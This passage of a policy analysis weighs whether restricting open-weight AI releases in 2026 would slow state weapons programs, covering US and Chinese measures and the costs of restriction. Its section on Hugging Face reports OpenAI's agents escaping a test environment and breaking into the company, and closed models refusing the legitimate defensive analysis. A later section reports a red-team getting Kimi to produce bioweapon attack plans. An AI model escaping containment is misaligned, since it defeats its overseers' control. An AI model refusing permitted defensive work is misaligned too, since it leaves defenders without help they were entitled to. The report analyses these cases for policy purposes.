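Even with faster development, defenders could not finish a vaccine during the lag, because they would not know which disease the state was working on. The 100 days start when an outbreak does. Before then, defenders can make candidate vaccines for likely threats and plan the trials. In early 2025, Uganda began a vaccine trial four days after declaring an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola that had no licensed vaccine, because researchers already had doses and a plan. A few months would be enough time for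 some preparations of this kind, but not to cover every dangerous family of viruses.

Rules for screening DNA orders are slow to write and easy to undo. The American rule in the table would have made federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences. Days after it was due to take effect in 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Technical fixes can be quicker. When Microsoft researchers found a weakness in screening software, they worked confidentially with the software's makers and had a fix within about a year. A similar fix could be finished within a twelve-month lag, though screening would do little to hinder a state.

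How much disease surveillance can improve in a few months depends on whether a network already exists. Laboratories that test sewage can add a known virus in weeks, while building a national network takes years. Detecting a new engineered disease also requires broader genetic sequencing than most networks do. Buchanan and colleagues report that participants in the Livermore workshop expected any use of biological weapons to be covert, which makes timely detection and attribution central. The participants thought that nobody had yet combined the available technologies into a layered defence. Testing human sewage would also be little help against attacks on crops and livestock.

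Attribution has the worst record. The deterrence that Guerra described to RAND depends on fast attribution, and an investigation that takes seven years is unlikely to deter a government. AI may speed up the laboratory work, but investigators would still need samples from possible sources and intelligence about suspects, which take time to collect.

Stockpiling is the best use of a short lag, because a government can buy masks, protective suits and existing medicines without knowing exactly what it will face. Manufacturers can also expand quickly. 3M roughly quadrupled its monthly American output of respirator masks during 2020. The participants at Livermore thought North Korea likely intends to spread biological agents over large areas of South Korea in a major war. Masks for soldiers and civilians there would help against many such agents, and some masks would also help against chemical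 weapons. A government can buy nothing comparable against nuclear weapons. Missile defences take years to build, and the final nuclear agreement with Iran took 20 months to negotiate even after the interim deal.

Four months is therefore enough to buy existing equipment, add a known disease to a working surveillance network and start preparing for vaccine trials. Twelve months might also be enough to build larger stocks, repair screening software and adapt an established vaccine. New screening laws, national surveillance networks and mass vaccination against a new disease take more than twelve months. Starting those a year earlier would gain more time than lengthening the lag from four months to twelve.

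## What it would cost to restrict open releases

Lengthening the lag requires stopping or delaying the release of weights that developers would otherwise publish. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments both considered restrictions on open-weight models. The measures Washington discussed would have changed very little of what a foreign weapons program can download, while those Beijing drafted could change a lot, depending on how officials apply them.

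### Whose access each measure changes

| Measure | Who has to comply | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| National ban on publishing weights above a capability threshold | Developers in that country | Everyone who would have downloaded their models, at home or abroad |
| National ban on using particular foreign models | Companies and agencies in that country | Only those companies and agencies |
| Delayed release | Developers that agree to it, or whose government requires it | Everyone who relies on open weights, until the delay ends |
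| International agreement on publication | Developers in all the member countries | Everyone who relies on open weights, except governments that can get models from their own developers |

An American ban on publishing model weights would stop releases such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. It would barely slow a weapons program, which could still download stronger Chinese models. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If only China banned publication, a state relying on open weights might therefore wait about three months longer for each new level of capability. The delay could be longer, because American developers built some of their biggest open releases of 2026 on Chinese models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

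A ban on using Chinese models would force Airbnb to replace the Alibaba model in its customer service agent, but a weapons laboratory abroad would keep its copy. Losing American business might not slow the developers much either. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (2026) found in a joint report that leading Chinese developers already run at heavy losses, with support from state funds and state-owned shareholders.

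Delayed release works only if every leading developer takes part. If one company holds back its weights for six months and a rival publishes an equally good model after two, the state waits only two months.

An international agreement is the only one of the four measures that could reliably lengthen the wait for North Korea, Iran and Russia, because it could hold back all the leading developers at once. It would not keep Chinese models from China's own weapons scientists. Governments would also have little to build on. Özcan and colleagues found no international consensus on open weights in 2025. That year's Paris AI summit declaration, which had 64 signatories, endorsed developing open-source AI, but neither the United States nor Britain signed it.

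### Washington

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Four days later, American media reported that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. On 22 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies that stole American intellectual property through covert, industrial-scale distillation.

The industry replied on 24 July with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It asked policymakers not to prohibit open weights, while accepting that they carry "real and distinct risks". The first 25 companies to sign included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. None of the 25 sold a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which mostly offer closed models, joined over the weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines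 up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), but Anthropic never signed. CBS News counted more than 70 signatories, but Microsoft's own list had passed 270 by 3 August.

Most of these companies stood to gain from what they were defending. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, and that companies such as Replit, which build products on other developers' models, want those models to be cheap. She suspects that OpenAI mainly feared the government deciding which models a company may offer. DoorDash signed too, and one of its founders has said the company uses Kimi for some internal tasks.

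Closed developers have a commercial interest in restricting open releases, because cheap open models put pressure on their prices. The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. OpenAI had signed the letter, and Anthropic said publicly that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic's statement and the report could both be true if it lobbied for something narrower than a ban.

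According to the same New York Times report, the White House preferred bans on specific Chinese models to a blanket ban. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Bessent and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, favoured a harsher approach, while the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, was more sympathetic to keeping the models available.

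Very little of this had become policy by the end of November. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had put no Chinese developer on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in response to the distillation allegations, though Z.ai was already on it. A month later, officials were discussing whether to make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes the idea as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing, but could not establish whether it was gaining support.

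The two House committees published their report on 20 November. Their chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A Homeland Security order already bars DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. The chairmen did not propose a general ban on private use, and their proposals would not stop a foreign government from downloading a model.

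In November the Commerce Department issued that autumn's only firm measure, an interim rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres in other countries (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*). The rule also covers Iran, North Korea and Russia. It applies above roughly the combined computing power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips (VOA, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*). That could slow a company that trains large models. But the weights of Kimi K3 fit in the memory of about twenty data-centre chips, so a weapons program could rent enough to run the model and stay far below the limit.

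The American measures do so little about weapons programs largely because officials designed them for other purposes. Officials and lawmakers worry that companies will come to depend on Chinese models, that the models carry propaganda or hidden flaws, and that their developers copied American work. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Rogin and Frankel that the problem with these models is "not that they're open-source" but that they are Chinese. Keeping Chinese models out of American power stations may be sensible, but it doesn't stop a foreign weapons laboratory from using them.

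### Beijing

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries should encourage open source, cooperation and sharing. In the same speech he then called for security and "controllability", both of which Chinese policy has long insisted on, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Many people took his support for open source as a promise that Chinese developers would keep publishing their models. Nine days before the speech, however, The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) that officials were discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

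On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out what it would mean for model weights. A developer would need a licence to export the weights of any model that meets one of three conditions:

1. Training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
2. The model has at least two trillion parameters.
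3. The model ranks in the world's top ten on a public measure of performance, usage, safety or efficiency.

No released Chinese model had met the first condition by late October, since the largest had used about a fifth of the required computing power. Only four met the second, including Kimi K3, while models from DeepSeek and Z.ai were below its threshold. The third is vague enough to cover almost any leading model, because rankings differ and a top-ten place on a single measure would be enough.

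If applied strictly, these rules would stop most of the releases that now determine how far open models lag behind closed ones. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the government has also promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source releases. The state-run Global Times says these amount to "immediate approval upon filing". Already published models are exempt, which gives companies a reason to publish their next ones before the rules become final.

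Since 16 October, China has required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies, although the list is still a draft. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration for open release within a week, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is only showing that it can cut off the supply of open models.

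A government can license the sale of a machine to one country and refuse it to another, but once it lets a company publish model weights, anyone can download them, including North Korea. The draft controls don't cover online access to Chinese models. That is the right choice for limiting weapons proliferation, because the developer of a hosted model can at least see who uses it. It is less clear whether Beijing would tell other governments what its companies saw.

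Weapons of mass destruction do not seem to be the main reason for the draft. The Commerce Ministry cited the risk that non-state actors or malicious organisations would attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the AI technologies whose export China would prohibit outright, and none concerns biology. Any delay to a foreign biological program would be a by-product of a policy on cyberattacks and trade secrets, and Beijing could relax that policy for reasons unrelated to weapons.

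Some Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent and Moonshot still publish theirs but have reduced their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### Price, research and privacy

The July letter argues that open weights keep AI cheap. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, so competition pushes the price close to the cost of computing. Demand for these models is strong. By summer 2026, Chinese models, most of them open-weight, accounted for almost 60% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, but the House committees also found that American companies were turning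 to Chinese models for their price, customisation and near-frontier performance, and that no American open-weight model offered the same combination.

The committees reply that the low prices may not last. State support partly explains them, and some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The committees compare the models to the cheap Chinese telecoms equipment that small American carriers bought for years, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody can raise the price of a model that a company has already downloaded under a permissive licence.

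How much users would lose also depends on the capability level at which a restriction begins. The signatories themselves say that organisations save money by using efficient, specialised models for everyday work and keeping frontier models for problems that need them. Restricting only the most capable open models would preserve most of that saving, but not for long if the threshold stayed fixed, because a frontier model often becomes a cheap everyday model two years later.

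The letter's main claim about research is that many outside experts can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagrees, and thinks open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as to make them easier. Neither side offers a measurement. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of open-weight models, so they used evidence from related fields, such as an estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the European Union's output. That figure covers far more than AI models, so a government cannot use it to estimate what a restriction would cost.

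Privacy is a more concrete benefit, but some users can get it without public weights. Airbnb says it uses a few Chinese models, and only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. Developers could offer similar arrangements by licensing their weights privately to vetted hosts, which would also preserve some competition on price. A hospital or ministry that insists on running models on its own machines would also need a licence, and small organisations and individual researchers would probably be the last to get one.

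The Cato Institute thinks the greatest danger of restricting open releases is to innovation and liberty. A government that decides which kinds of model people may have could interfere with their access to information. Supporters of a narrow restriction can reply that governments already control a few dangerous technologies without controlling the rest. That reply is stronger for a rule about help with biological weapons than for one that restricts models for their general capability.

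### Allies' independence

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving its two most advanced models to any foreigner, anywhere. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or compensation. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and most other countries cannot afford to train such models themselves.

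Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that these countries keep open-weight models as a hedge, along with guaranteed access to closed models and shared regional computing. Restricting open releases would remove part of that hedge soon after Washington had shown why a hedge is useful. Allies would therefore have reason to resist an American proposal even if they shared its aims.

Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that the hedge also carries political risk. Most of the best open models come from China, and the October draft shows that Beijing could stop future releases. Weights that a country has already downloaded would still work but would become outdated. An agreement could reduce the loss to allies if it gave their governments and companies licensed copies of the models it kept from the public. However, each copy would be another target for theft, and a thief would get a model with no open equivalent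 on the way.

### Defence, and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models for download. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help to analyse the attack. Safeguards on closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, blocked the work because they mistook the analysis of an attack for an attack. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on their own servers. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said afterwards that hosted models' guardrails had stopped them, "so we needed an open model". (The Cato Institute uses the episode to defend open models too, but names Claude as the attacker by mistake.)

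The incident is good evidence for the letter's claim that defenders sometimes need models as capable as the attackers'. It also shows a weakness of safeguards that judge a request by its content, since defenders and attackers handle the same material. Biological defence could have the same problem, because a filter may well block the same requests from a vaccine laboratory as from a weapons laboratory.

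But Hugging Face needed a model that would do the work, and publishing weights is only one way to provide that. A closed developer could lift the block for defenders it has vetted. Anthropic already gives selected organisations Mythos Preview, a model it has kept from general release, for defensive security work. Such arrangements help only organisations that join before an attack begins, and a company under attack may not want to send stolen passwords and internal records to anyone else's computers.

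GLM-5.2 was about a month old in July. If open releases had lagged by another eight months, Hugging Face would still have had an open model to use, the best one from the previous autumn. Nobody has reported whether an older model could have done the analysis.

### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

Restrictions might prevent harm by people without state backing, even if they didn't delay weapons programs at all. The clearest evidence concerns hacking. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

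A hacker can use a new model on the day it appears, so each extra month before open models catch up keeps the new capability from hackers for roughly a month. This benefit recurs with every generation of models. The same month may not delay a state weapons program at all if something other than AI is holding the program up. Small terrorist groups fall in between, since they need time to turn advice into a weapon but have less time than a government.

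Restriction would prevent only part of this misuse, since criminals could continue with the models they already have. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-assisted attacks have so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software, which an older model may be able to exploit. Closed models can be misused too. In the first reported case of a largely autonomous espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about thirty organisations.

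The potential harm is much larger in biology, but the evidence is much weaker. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard, after a week's work, got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce plans for attacks with biological and other weapons. Producing a plan is easier than producing one that works, and novices in Hong and colleagues' trial completed the core laboratory tasks no more often with AI than without it. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, expects models' cyber abilities, "and soon the bio ability", to become good enough to do real harm. If he is right, the argument from terrorism will get stronger, and a government could reasonably restrict open releases for that reason alone.

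### The delay and its political price

In the earlier example of a ten-year program, lengthening the lag from four months to twelve delayed the weapon by two to four months, depending on how easily the state could find a substitute. An American rule alone would achieve almost none of that delay while Chinese developers keep releasing open models, so it would require Beijing's cooperation, which Beijing may not give. If there were a one in five chance that the United States and China agreed on such a restriction and enforced it, the expected delay would be two to three and a half weeks.

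A restriction would also affect ordinary users for longer than it delays a weapons program. If governments keep the lag at twelve months for ten years, everyone who relies on open weights will spend those ten years using models eight months older than they otherwise would. A weapons program is delayed by two to four months only once, because delays from successive models do not add up. The total benefit could be larger than a single example suggests, because the restriction would affect every program that depended on open weights, including ones that had not started yet. But only a few governments are likely to have such programs, while millions of people use open weights.

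Governments would also have to use political influence to restrict open releases. More than 270 companies had opposed a ban within ten days of the letter's publication, and allies would see a ban as another American attempt to control their access to AI. When the United States tightened the rules on rented chips, China accused it of breaking an understanding between them and threatened to respond. Washington can ask Beijing for only a limited number of favours, so to slow North Korea's weapons programs, it might gain more by asking China to watch the equipment and materials that cross China's border with North Korea, since those are harder to replace than a model.

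The case for restricting open releases would be stronger if a model could do something that a program's own specialists could not do at all. The state would then lose the whole extra eight months instead of a fraction of them, and an agreement might be worth a serious diplomatic effort. The case would be stronger still if the same model made terrorists much more dangerous. A government that restricts releases to stop criminals and terrorists also gets any resulting delay to state programs, without burdening users further. Restricting releases mainly to slow state programs is harder to justify, because it burdens every user of open models for a delay of a few months to programs that can often work around the restrictions.

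### Filtering the training data

Developers can make a model less dangerous by leaving hazardous material out of its training data, and still publish the weights. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though no method eliminates the risk.

Moonshot's latest release suggests that a developer can weaken one dangerous ability without giving up much else. The company scaled back offensive cyber abilities in Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model still led all open-weight models on the general index in Raschka's comparison. Weakening one ability this way can lengthen open models' lag in that subject without lengthening their general lag, so most users lose little.

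Filtering is better suited to stopping novices than states. A state's laboratory has textbooks, journals, its own records and people who understand them, and it can train the published model further on whatever the developer left out. That takes time and skill, so filtering may still delay a weaker program by some months. Filtering also hinders legitimate scientists, since a model that knows little virology is less useful for designing vaccines. Each developer decides for itself what to filter, and Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

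### Staged release

A developer can also release a model in steps, first to evaluators and selected defenders, then as a service, and finally as open weights. In the eleven days between Kimi K3's launch and the planned release of its weights, the British and American government institutes tested the model and published their preliminary assessment of its cyber capabilities. Before Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems.

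An eleven-day stage before publication would not noticeably delay a weapons program, but in cybersecurity it may be long enough to repair the most serious flaws. Biological defenses cannot be updated for millions of people overnight, as software can. In biology, a short stage would mainly serve to find out whether a model is dangerous while it can still be withheld.

Restricting open releases requires somebody with the authority to stop them. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, in which a developer may open a model further only once there is credible evidence that the risks are under control. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, opposes a ban but wants a federal agency to test all models for safety, wherever they come from. An American agency could bar American companies from using a Chinese model that failed, but it could not stop a Chinese developer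 such as Moonshot from publishing it. The test would therefore affect a foreign weapons program only if China ran a similar one and acted on the result.

### Trading an antitrust safe harbor for open releases

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market American think tank, proposes offering AI developers antitrust protection in exchange for more open releases. The leading American developers have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbor, which would legally protect competitors that cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation. Under the institute's proposal, companies that use this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

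Its main purpose is commercial. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models made up 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face and American ones 36.5%. The institute thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies release open models irregularly, which makes them hard to plan around.

Under the bargain, cooperation against theft and distillation could slow Chinese developers and close off some of the other ways to get a frontier model, which would lengthen a weapons program's wait, but the scheduled releases could shorten it. If the American models were no better than the Chinese ones already available, a weapons program would gain nothing from them. But the institute wants them to be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, and then the lag would shrink by however far ahead they were. The institute admits that only a narrow range of models would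 be strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish and no threat to their developers' intellectual property.

Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the risk evaluations. If they are strict about biology and chemistry, American companies could publish models that are excellent at programming and office work but withhold those that would help a weapons laboratory. With a fixed schedule, defenders would also know when to expect a new open model, which they now have to guess. However, Chinese models would still be online even if American ones became popular, so a state that found the American releases too carefully screened could download a model from a company that had screened less.
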